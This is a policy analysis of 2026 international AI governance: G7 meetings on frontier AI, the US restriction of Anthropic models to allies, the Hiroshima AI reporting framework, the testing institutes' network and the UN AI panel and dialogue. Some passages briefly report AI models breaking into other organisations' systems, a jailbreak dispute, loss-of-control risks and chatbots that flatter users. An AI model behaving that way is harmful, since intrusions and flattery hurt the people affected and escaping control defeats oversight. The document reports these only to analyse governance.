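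The leaders' working lunch on 17 June with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies was more unusual. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), leaders had held a formal summit session with business executives only once before, with internet companies at Deauville in 2011. Trump brought to the lunch the secretaries of the treasury, commerce and state, who are responsible for American financial policy, export controls and diplomacy.

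Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI saying that countries and companies were "coalescing" around the idea. Lehane hoped common standards would also help secure continued access to the models. An OpenAI official said Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney once chaired. These accounts of the leaders' reactions come from OpenAI itself, and the leaders did not adopt the proposal in their statement on growth.

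The other executives had similar ideas. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. A source quoted in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) said Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted cooperation on model access and the chip trade, and wanted to exclude China. Altman also told the leaders not to leave their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine", according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

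### Would standards be enough?

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American telecoms regulator, replied two weeks later in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He thought the companies mostly wanted to avoid a patchwork of national rules, and that purely technical standards would give them this while letting governments appear to be acting. He argued that the leaders should still accept the offer, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and someone enforced them.

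Wheeler used finance as a model. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which makes banks wary of dealing with it. Wheeler also cites the Basel Committee, which writes capital rules that national regulators impose on banks. The point about enforcement holds, although the history is slightly wrong, since central bank governors set up the committee in 1974 and only its Basel III rules followed the 2008 crisis.

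It is less clear who would enforce rules for AI. Banks follow the Basel rules because each country has a regulator that can punish them. The United States has most of the leading AI developers, but Trump's executive order of 2 June created only a voluntary framework for the government to see new models before release, and expressly ruled out requiring a licence. Many of Wheeler's examples of good conduct are about competition, such as giving rival developers access to computing power, so a company could follow all of those and still release a dangerous model.

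### What became of the "trusted partners" scheme?

The scheme grew out of the American order of 12 June. The order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic shut down the two models concerned, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the order partly to a dispute over a possible jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards that an adversary might exploit.

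At the opening dinner in Evian, delegates discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", mainly with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. The partners could have been countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. No European bank had access to Mythos at the time, although banks feared attacks by people using it, and the EU wanted to study the model. President Macron argued that access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that Washington might switch off at any moment. Von der Leyen made the argument in a friendlier way at the lunch, telling the leaders that Europe and America already relied on each other's technology, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI as they hash out 'trusted partners' scheme*.

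One diplomat told Reuters not to expect a statement on the scheme, and the leaders did not mention it in their passage on frontier AI. Macron predicted progress within weeks. Access did improve in that time, but not because the G7 had agreed a scheme.

On 26 June the American government let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick's letter called these vetted users "trusted partners", a different meaning from the phrase's earlier one, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions but reserved the right to reconsider. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the American government on standards and report malicious activity to it, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

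Pressure from the allies may have helped. But investors were also warning that the ban gave Chinese developers time to catch up, and the conditions in the letter were between Washington and one company. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases.

In August, the security ministers of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand committed to "enabling timely access to frontier models" as part of their work with industry (Five Country Ministerial (2026)). In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, although the institute had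 been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An American official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model.

By 12 October Washington had changed its mind and would let developers give Britain early access again, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). That report covered only Britain, and no G7-wide scheme has become public. Allies have gained access only through American decisions about one company or one country, which Washington can reverse as easily as it made them.

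### October: more risks, fewer guests

When the digital ministers met again, France put AI security on the agenda alongside the protection of children. Japan's internal affairs ministry published a provisional translation of the resulting chair's statement, which 春夏冬 describes in detail. The ministers now referred to "frontier AI models" and sorted the risks into two groups. The first covered cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that might lead to a loss of control, and the second covered deliberate misuse for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

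Loss of control was a new topic since the May meeting. The participants' rank can't explain its addition, because digital ministers met both times. The break-ins disclosed over the summer are the obvious explanation.

The ministers discussed what developers could do to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's life, including before release. France also recorded that members needed a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. For the practical work, the ministers looked to existing bodies, including the OECD, the network of testing institutes and the main standards organisations, with developers cooperating voluntarily.

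A footnote lists the G7's four existing groups of officials as the channels for coordination. If a model broke into a foreign bank, all four might have a reason to act. The digital group would want to know what had gone wrong with the model, and the cybersecurity agencies would want to know how it got in. The financial authorities would need to find out whether other banks were at risk, and the foreign ministries would need to decide how to deal with the other government.

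The proposed high-level group would help these channels work together, especially when a serious problem was developing quickly and cut across several subjects. The ministers did not create it, and probably couldn't have done so alone, because digital ministers have no authority over their colleagues in finance and foreign affairs. 春夏冬 observes that Japan would have to settle its own arrangements between ministries before it could participate fully.

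Only the G7 members and the OECD took part in the ministers' discussion of AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined for the item on children. The leaders had involved more countries in June. The presidents of Egypt and South Korea attended the lunch on frontier AI, and both countries, along with Kenya, supported the growth statement that contained the three sentences on frontier AI.

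The ministers' choice of the G7 makes some sense if they expected to discuss security weaknesses, and they described it as a place for like-minded states to coordinate. But the G7 left out South Korea, which co-hosted the 2024 AI summit and belonged to the small group that backed government testing at Bletchley.

### Continuity and detail

People who know the G7 often say that ministers provide continuity and detail while leaders provide authority across departments. The 2026 meetings support the claim about ministers fairly well. The October discussion explicitly built on the May declaration and the Hiroshima process, and risk assessment was a subject in both May and October. The leaders' June passage on frontier AI mentions neither the declaration nor the process.

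However, some of that continuity came from the leaders, whose deadline on children gave the digital ministers a reason to meet again before the end of the year, with AI security also on the agenda. The October statement covers far more of the problem than the leaders did in June, but it commits only France, whereas all the leaders endorsed their three vague sentences.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto measures whether members keep their summit commitments. It gives each member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. It then turns the average into a percentage by adding one and dividing by two, so a member that partially complied with every commitment would score 50%.

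Kirton, who directs the group, reports average compliance of 74% with the G7's commitments on AI and quantum technology, with the United States at 76%. For the AI, quantum and digital commitments that leaders made at Kananaskis, Canada, in 2025, average compliance was 91% (+0.82 on the original scale), with the United States at 84%. Trump was president at the time, so the American score is some evidence against the idea that his government ignores what it signs at the G7.

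A high score can also mean that the promise was easy. The Evian leaders asked finance ministers to "further discuss" AI, and one good meeting would satisfy that request. The group also measures whether a government did what it promised, which doesn't show that it acted because of the promise. The 2025 statement on AI was mostly about prosperity, so the 91% score is a poor guide to how members would treat a demanding promise on safety.

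The Kananaskis summit does not show whether ministerials raise compliance. Digital ministers met that December and followed up on the leaders' promises to small firms, but there is nothing to compare a single summit's average compliance with. Governments also tend to hold ministerials on subjects where they already want to act, so compliance would probably be higher on those subjects even if the meetings made no difference. A fair test would compare similar promises with and without a follow-up ministerial.

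### Authority, and what leaders did with it

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, is the best-known account of how leaders strike deals across subjects. Putnam treats diplomacy as two games played at once. Governments bargain with one another, and each also bargains with the groups at home whose consent it needs, such as legislators, departments and industries. A government's "win-set" is the set of agreements those groups would accept. Governments can reach a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it helps a negotiator who can truthfully say that parliament will accept nothing more.

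Putnam's main example is the G7 summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by about 1% of national output, the United States agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices, and Japan promised to aim for faster growth. In each country, some officials and politicians already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but they were too weak to get it adopted until the international deal gave them extra support. An energy minister couldn't have offered the German stimulus, and a finance minister would have struggled to deliver the change in American oil prices.

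A similar trade was possible at Evian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington loses 2 points and Europe gains 4 when Washington gives allies secure access to models. When Europe accepts American-led standards, it loses 1 point and Washington gains 3. Neither deal would pass by itself, because one side would lose. Together they leave Washington 1 point ahead and Europe 3. Lehane described roughly this bargain when he linked standards to continued access, and the leaders and ministers who could have made it were there.

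They didn't make the deal, and Putnam's theory suggests some reasons. American security officials wanted to examine models before foreigners did, which limited what Trump could easily offer. The other members were reluctant to depend on the United States at all. Bitter notes that the guests at the lunch included AI executives from every G7 country, and takes this as a sign that the allies wanted technology of their own. Within two weeks, Washington restored access in exchange for promises from Anthropic, so it no longer had a ban to trade away and the allies had less reason to make concessions for a guarantee.

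The claim about leaders' authority is correct, but in 2026 they used that authority mostly to assign tasks. The high-level group would be a modest test of whether they want to do more, because it needs very little money but requires several departments in each country to cooperate. France holds the G7 presidency until the end of December, and the United States takes over in 2027. If France leaves the question open, the US government, which restricted its allies' access to the models, will decide whether to put the group on the agenda.

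## Who does the work between meetings?

No permanent official is responsible for keeping the proposed high-level group on the agenda once the G7 presidency changes. Many declarations lapse this way. After a summit, the host's team breaks up and the delegates return to their ordinary work. Unless someone records who promised what, asks about progress and drafts the next text, a promise survives only if the next host cares about it. Nobody had this job for the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds before the Paris summit. When the companies' safety frameworks came due, private groups such as METR and the Midas Project did the checking.

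A secretariat could have put a draft on thresholds in front of the ministers. France could still have refused to discuss them, but dropping the subject would at least have been a visible choice.

The Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for developers, began in the same year as the AI summits. It has lasted through three changes of G7 presidency and a change of government in Washington, and the OECD's permanent staff run its reporting system. This is some evidence that permanent staff help, although the process has also lasted because it requires very little of anyone.

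### The OECD and the partnership it absorbed

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. They consist of five values for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. They have no legal force, but the G20 based its own principles on them. Yoichi Iida, a former Japanese official who chairs the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, told a panel in 2025 that Japan's new AI law owed a lot to the OECD principles, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). Iida is not a neutral source, but a national law is a more solid result than most declarations have produced.

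Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2018 as an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States at first refused to join, then became a founding member in 2020, partly to shape the partnership and to build a coalition that would isolate China. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) attributes GPAI's later troubles to its structure, money and mandate.

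Two centres, in Montreal and Paris, oversaw all the substantive work, so the other members felt the founders were in control. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary. Governments also found it nearly impossible to give money to centres that belonged to other governments. Funding was uncertain and staff kept leaving. The experts believed they were there to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries wanted them only to supply practical tools. The experts produced little that governments could use. The OECD's own expert group filled the gap with a definition of AI, a way of classifying AI systems and early work on tracking incidents.

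GPAI had a secretariat hosted by the OECD, so staff alone are clearly not enough to make a forum effective. Brookings puts the minimum for a new international body at $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is far less than companies spend on AI, but a ministry has to take it from another part of its budget.

In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI work. The combined body has 44 members, six of them from outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and Singapore. The merger gave the partnership access to the OECD's regular dues as well as voluntary contributions. Brookings expected this to solve the partnership's problems, but made that forecast only two months after the announcement.

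Its analysts also doubt that AI needs a central secretariat. They argue that the OECD, the testing institutes, the summits and other bodies already provide continuity for one another as presidencies rotate. This works when one body has accepted a particular job, as the OECD did for the Hiroshima process. But none of these bodies took over the work on the thresholds promised in Seoul.

### From a leaders' instruction to a questionnaire

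At Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a process for discussions that year on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. In December, the digital ministers adopted guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a more detailed code of conduct for developers of advanced systems, and the leaders endorsed both.

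The code lists 11 actions. Under it, developers should assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release, and look for vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards. They should share information about incidents, protect their systems against intruders and insiders, and help users recognise AI-generated content. Other actions concern research, technical standards and personal data.

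Governments still had no way to find out whether anyone was following the code. In March 2024, under the Italian presidency, ministers agreed in the Trento Declaration to develop one, and the G7 asked the OECD to design it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer. The G7 settled the questions at the end of the year, and the reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, almost 21 months after the leaders' instruction.

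The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). They covered:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and secures its information
- what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits
- who is responsible for governance and incidents
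- how it labels AI-generated content
- what safety research it funds
- what it does for wider human interests, such as health or education

Companies answered in their own words, at any length. Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, keeps the seven sections but mixes multiple-choice and written answers. It separates model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI, so that each can focus on the relevant questions. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

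An organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or GPAI, or that adhered to the OECD's AI Principles. China meets none of these conditions, and no Chinese organisation appears in the register.

Almost nobody checks the answers. An organisation attests that its report is true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's staff confirm that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They may ask for supporting information in private, and can remove an organisation from the public list if its report is found to be inaccurate or inconsistent with its actions. But the OECD has not assigned anyone to look for such discrepancies.

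### Did 56 companies join in May?

Tunisie Focus, citing the French newspaper *Le Monde*, reported that 56 new companies had joined the process at the G7 ministers' meeting in May 2026. Those companies had only promised to report, so the figure doesn't conflict with the 31 reports in October.

| Date | Organisations | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 19 | First batch of reports under the original version |
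| End of 2025 | 25 | All who had reported under the original version |
| Late May 2026 | 56 | Promises to report under version 2.0 |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 | First batch of reports under version 2.0 |
| 30 November 2026 | 35 | All who had reported under version 2.0 |

The OECD (2026) published the 56 names behind the May figure, although Japan's ministry counted 57. Sixteen of them had already filed reports under the original version, so they were not new. Tunisie Focus named Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral AI as newcomers, but only Mistral was new.

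By 2 October, 21 of the 56 organisations had kept their promise. Ten others that were not on the May list, including Anthropic, had also filed, bringing the total to 31. Four more reports followed in November, all from organisations not on the list. Mistral and Amazon had still not filed under version 2.0 at the end of that month. The promise had no firm deadline, though the OECD had encouraged organisations to file by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis.

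There was also a good deal of turnover as the number of participants rose from 19 to 31. Nine of the 25 original participants had not returned by the end of November, when their last reports were all more than a year old. Fifteen of the 31 were new, and nine of those were French. 春夏冬 points out that the number of Japanese companies stayed at seven. A country seems to be good at recruiting its own companies while it holds the presidency, so the American presidency in 2027 could help if the US government is interested.

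Most of the newcomers are not companies that governments worry about. One is RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and one of the returning participants is a Korean preparatory school. The OECD (2026) wanted version 2.0 to reach smaller firms and organisations that only use AI, and it is doing so. For frontier safety, it matters more that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft filed again, and that Meta and xAI have never filed.

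### Does reporting change anything?

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what the reports contain. The researchers read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed developers and others. They broadly support the framework, which gives their criticism more weight.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models, which made them hard to compare. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and many didn't separate what they were already doing from what they planned. Some of the largest developers, which had the most resources and faced the most scrutiny, gave less detail and linked to their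 own online documents instead. Companies can change those documents later, so a report that relies on links isn't a reliable record of what the company said at the time.

The questions were partly to blame, because many covered whether an organisation did something but not how. Multiple-choice questions should make the new reports easier to compare, but they could also make it easier for organisations to give superficial answers.

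Some participants said that filling in the form had clarified who was responsible for what and got their technical, legal and executive teams talking, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. That is plausible, since someone has to collect the answers from every department. But these are the participants' own accounts, and organisations that saw no point in the exercise were probably less likely to take part. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had filed a report.

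Participants also strongly opposed ranking the reports, because a company could get a low score for being honest about its weaknesses. The objection is reasonable, but without some comparison, a careful company gains little over a careless one that writes well. Bogen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies would state which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined and what the auditor found. Governments and large customers could also take good reports into account when they buy AI.

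None of this research measured whether the framework changed companies' practices. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed reports more than a year before their models got into other organisations' systems in 2026. This is weak evidence against reporting, because a questionnaire can't close an internet connection that someone left open. But it does show how different an annual, unchecked document is from the quick exchange of incident information that G7 ministers discussed in October. Voluntary reporting probably changes little for the leading developers, most of which already publish similar material under legal pressure. The form may be a useful starting point for a smaller firm with no safety policy.

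### Widening the club without reopening the rules

Seven governments and the EU wrote the Hiroshima code but wanted companies and countries elsewhere to use it. Japan therefore launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD ministerial in May 2024. According to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, 49 countries and regions had joined by then. By August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the EU.

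Joining is easy because a government only has to declare its support for the spirit of the process and takes on no legal duty. Members can attend meetings and get help with applying the code. This arrangement avoids a new negotiation among 70 governments, but it leaves most of them supporting a code they had no part in drafting.

Attendance suggests that support is often weak. The group had 66 members when it met in Tokyo in March 2026. Only 34 took part, nine at ministerial level, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Brazil came as an observer.

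The action plan from that meeting is a list of voluntary projects, mostly workshops, training and websites. A few are more substantial. Singapore and Japan are comparing the code with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide to AI governance, so that a company following one can see what the other adds. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) also listed a workshop by SaferAI on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. Most members, though, are probably more interested in the World Bank's AI courses than in work on frontier models.

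### The testing institutes

The network that the leaders proposed in Seoul began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It links government bodies that test advanced models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy took part in the leaders' session but are not separate members, while Kenya joined the network without having been at the session.

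In December 2025 members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the network's coordinator. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name also suited the Trump administration, which had already taken "safety" out of the American institute's name, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). Britain's institute had become the AI Security Institute. The network mostly studies how to test models, as its new name suggests.

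Two competent institutes can easily get different results from the same model. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will record a 20% success rate. If another allows ten independent attempts and counts any success as a pass, the pass rate will be about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both have measured correctly, but a government that compared the two figures without knowing the methods would be badly misled.

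The network has published three joint exercises.

- **November 2024:** The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot. Members compared how their settings affected the results and ran the model on two testing platforms, to see whether the tools could work together.
- **February 2025:** Members tested models in different languages, with Singapore, Japan and Britain in the lead, and also worked on cybersecurity.
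- **July 2025:** Members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

The part of the July exercise on fraud and leaks covered nine languages. Two models acted as agents while two others judged their behaviour, and people then reviewed the results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that members cared more about the problems of testing the models than about the models' scores. Governments therefore learned about testing methods from the exercises, but not whether a model was safe to release.

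Some of those lessons now appear in shared advice. Members agree that evaluators should state in advance what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, check the transcripts for errors and report uncertainty. They also want tests to cover different languages, because safeguards may work in one and fail in another. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a whole system with its tools rather than just the model.

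The member institutes had finished their first guidance for independent evaluators by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. It covers the choice of tests, the settings that make results comparable, and elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. The institutes also published separate papers on some of the open questions. Canada's paper argued for openness in general but for withholding material that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

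Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. It probably is, but it has no power over developers or its own members. It can't demand access to a model, stop a release or make a government act on a test result. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold their newest models from Britain, which coordinates the network. China is not a member, so the network doesn't help the two leading AI powers compare results.

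Its joint testing has also slowed. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published exercise after July 2025. Members may be testing together privately, but no published joint test covers a model released in the past 16 months.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

Britain commissioned and has paid for the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley had backed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the work, and a team of researchers drafts the text from published evidence. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on the drafts. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit in 2024, and full editions came out before Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

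Bengio and the writers decide what goes into the AI report, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report can appear every year and be blunt about gaps in knowledge. Kerry and colleagues quote its finding that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate". But no government has endorsed the wording, so a minister who dislikes a conclusion can ignore it.

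The report assesses evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments. Even a clear finding that models had become more dangerous would not oblige anyone to call a meeting. The report also depends on one sponsor, Britain, much as GPAI depended on two. A UN scientific panel now does similar work with a mandate from all 193 member states, which makes it easier for a future British government to stop funding the report.

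## What can a forum of 193 states do?

The UN's scientific panel on AI and its discussion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, come from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the member states adopted in September 2024. They offer governments a common account of the evidence and a place to discuss it, and they include the many countries that the G7 and the early AI summits left out. Neither body can test models or make rules.

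### From a compact to a panel and a dialogue

António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, had already set up an advisory body on AI. By 2024 its recommendations included an exchange for technical standards, a framework for sharing data and a small AI office at the UN, according to a United Nations record of his remarks. The member states were more cautious. In August 2025 they put the Compact's decision into effect by passing the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution created the panel and the Dialogue but no new office, and asked Guterres to staff both "within existing resources and mandates".

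Even the resolution on a Scientific Panel on AI took most of a year to agree. UN officials consulted governments in January and February 2025, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The third revision of the draft, published in June, made explicit that the resolution covered only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly adopted the final version without a vote.

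| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | All member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discuss cooperation and share good practice |
| Output | One report a year, plus shorter briefs | A summary by two co-chairs |
| Decisions | May not prescribe policy | None at the 2026 session; the 2027 co-chairs seek "common understandings" |
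| Term | Three years | Sessions in 2026 and 2027; the Assembly may then extend it |

Guterres proposed the panel's members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The panel has no power to demand information from developers, so it depends on what they and outside researchers publish.

The co-chairs of each Dialogue choose its main topics and draft its summary, which resembles a chair's statement at the G7. The 2027 co-chairs must also hold consultations between governments and look for agreement on priorities. These consultations are the closest the process comes to a negotiation, and their result will go into a review of the whole Compact.

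The Dialogue might not survive that review. It meets annually under the resolution, but the Assembly scheduled only two sessions and left the decision on whether to continue both bodies to the review. Tanner and colleagues write that the second session, in New York in May 2027, will coincide with the review, but the resolution places the review in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which doesn't open until September 2027.

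### Geneva: what governments wanted

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, no earlier international forum on AI had brought all 193 member states together. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

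Guterres's claim can't be literally true, because the Assembly had adopted resolutions on AI in 2024. He presumably meant international meetings devoted to AI. If all 193 countries came to Geneva, 82 of them had been to such a meeting before, which is roughly consistent with the 90 or so countries and organisations that endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February.

UN officials had spent six months consulting governments and others, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with computing, skills and the ability to manage AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. This ranking is a useful warning for anyone who wants the UN to concentrate on frontier models, although the submissions came from whoever chose to write and so don't measure world opinion. Most governments have no frontier developer to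 regulate, but their ministries lack engineers and their universities lack computing power. A forum in which these governments are the majority will tend to discuss those problems.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about economic growth and adopting AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of that office, had led the US delegation in New Delhi five months earlier. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's top official for digital policy, gave the EU's statement, which asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

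Guterres wanted the meeting to do more than its mandate provided for. In his opening speech, published by the United Nations, he put safety first among four priorities. He argued that when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, "safety travels with the technology". He also renewed a call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue isn't allowed to deal with.

In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a roadmap with a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and minimum transparency requirements. But the Geneva co-chairs had a mandate only to write a summary, so governments could not take up such a plan before the 2027 consultations.

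Two weeks after Geneva, Tanner and colleagues discussed the results with a group of AI policy specialists. Several saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion there abstract and couldn't see what it would lead to.

### What the panel found, and what it wouldn't recommend

The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. They said that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

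Some of the findings directly concern frontier AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The software tasks that AI agents can complete are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users or agree with them too readily. On inequality, it argued that countries need influence over how AI develops as well as access to it.

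The co-chairs declined to recommend any policy, saying that doing so would politicise the panel's work. They had little choice, since the Assembly had asked for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports. The restriction probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same evidence. It also allows a government to welcome the finding about control methods without acting on it.

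In a July critique cited by Tanner and colleagues, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others argued that the panel's preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. The panel's rules leave room for such doubts. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures or say which interests should disqualify someone. An employee of an AI company may serve. Governments also have some influence, because Guterres had to give "due consideration" to their nominees and the Assembly made the appointments.

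None of this shows that any member has slanted the findings. A smaller problem is that the panel's report is not a fully independent check on the International AI Safety Report, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and leads the Safety Report. Participants in the July discussion thought the two reports had helped governments converge on a common list of risks. That is useful for diplomacy, but the reports confirm each other less strongly than two entirely separate ones would.

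### September: 135 speeches and one refusal

AI became a major subject at the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders that September. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned it in their speeches, compared with about 50 the year before and three in 2017. Some leaders, including President Donald Trump, mentioned AI without asking for regulation.

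On 22 September Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said that the leading AI countries must share information about new dangers. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, wanted regulation. Trump spoke after both and rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

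A senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, had already taken this position in June, when he offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to a global framework, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He meant partnerships among free-market economies that would let each country contribute to new technology. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, though it was also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization. China risks little by being open to UN oversight while American opposition makes a strict version unlikely.

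The Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech. It had first debated the subject in July 2023. Unlike the Dialogue, the 15-member Council can deal with military AI and adopt decisions that bind every UN member. If a frontier model caused an international crisis, the Council could in theory order states to act.

But any of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) can veto a resolution. Binding limits on frontier models would therefore need the consent of the United States and China, the two governments with the most to lose from them. After Trump's speech, countries could use the meeting to raise concerns, but they had no realistic prospect of agreeing on binding rules.

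### Why did Bridgetown negotiate nothing?

Two months later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The organisers planned calls to action and pledges but no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill told Goldberg that the summit was one step in a longer process, and that it aimed to clarify the practical parts of a common approach without imposing one model on everyone.

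There were probably other, less diplomatic reasons. The Assembly had needed seven months of consultation and bargaining just to agree on how a panel and a two-day meeting would work. Guterres had proposed the framework only in September and was due to leave office at the end of December. A text that had to satisfy Washington would have taken longer than he had left, or had little substance.

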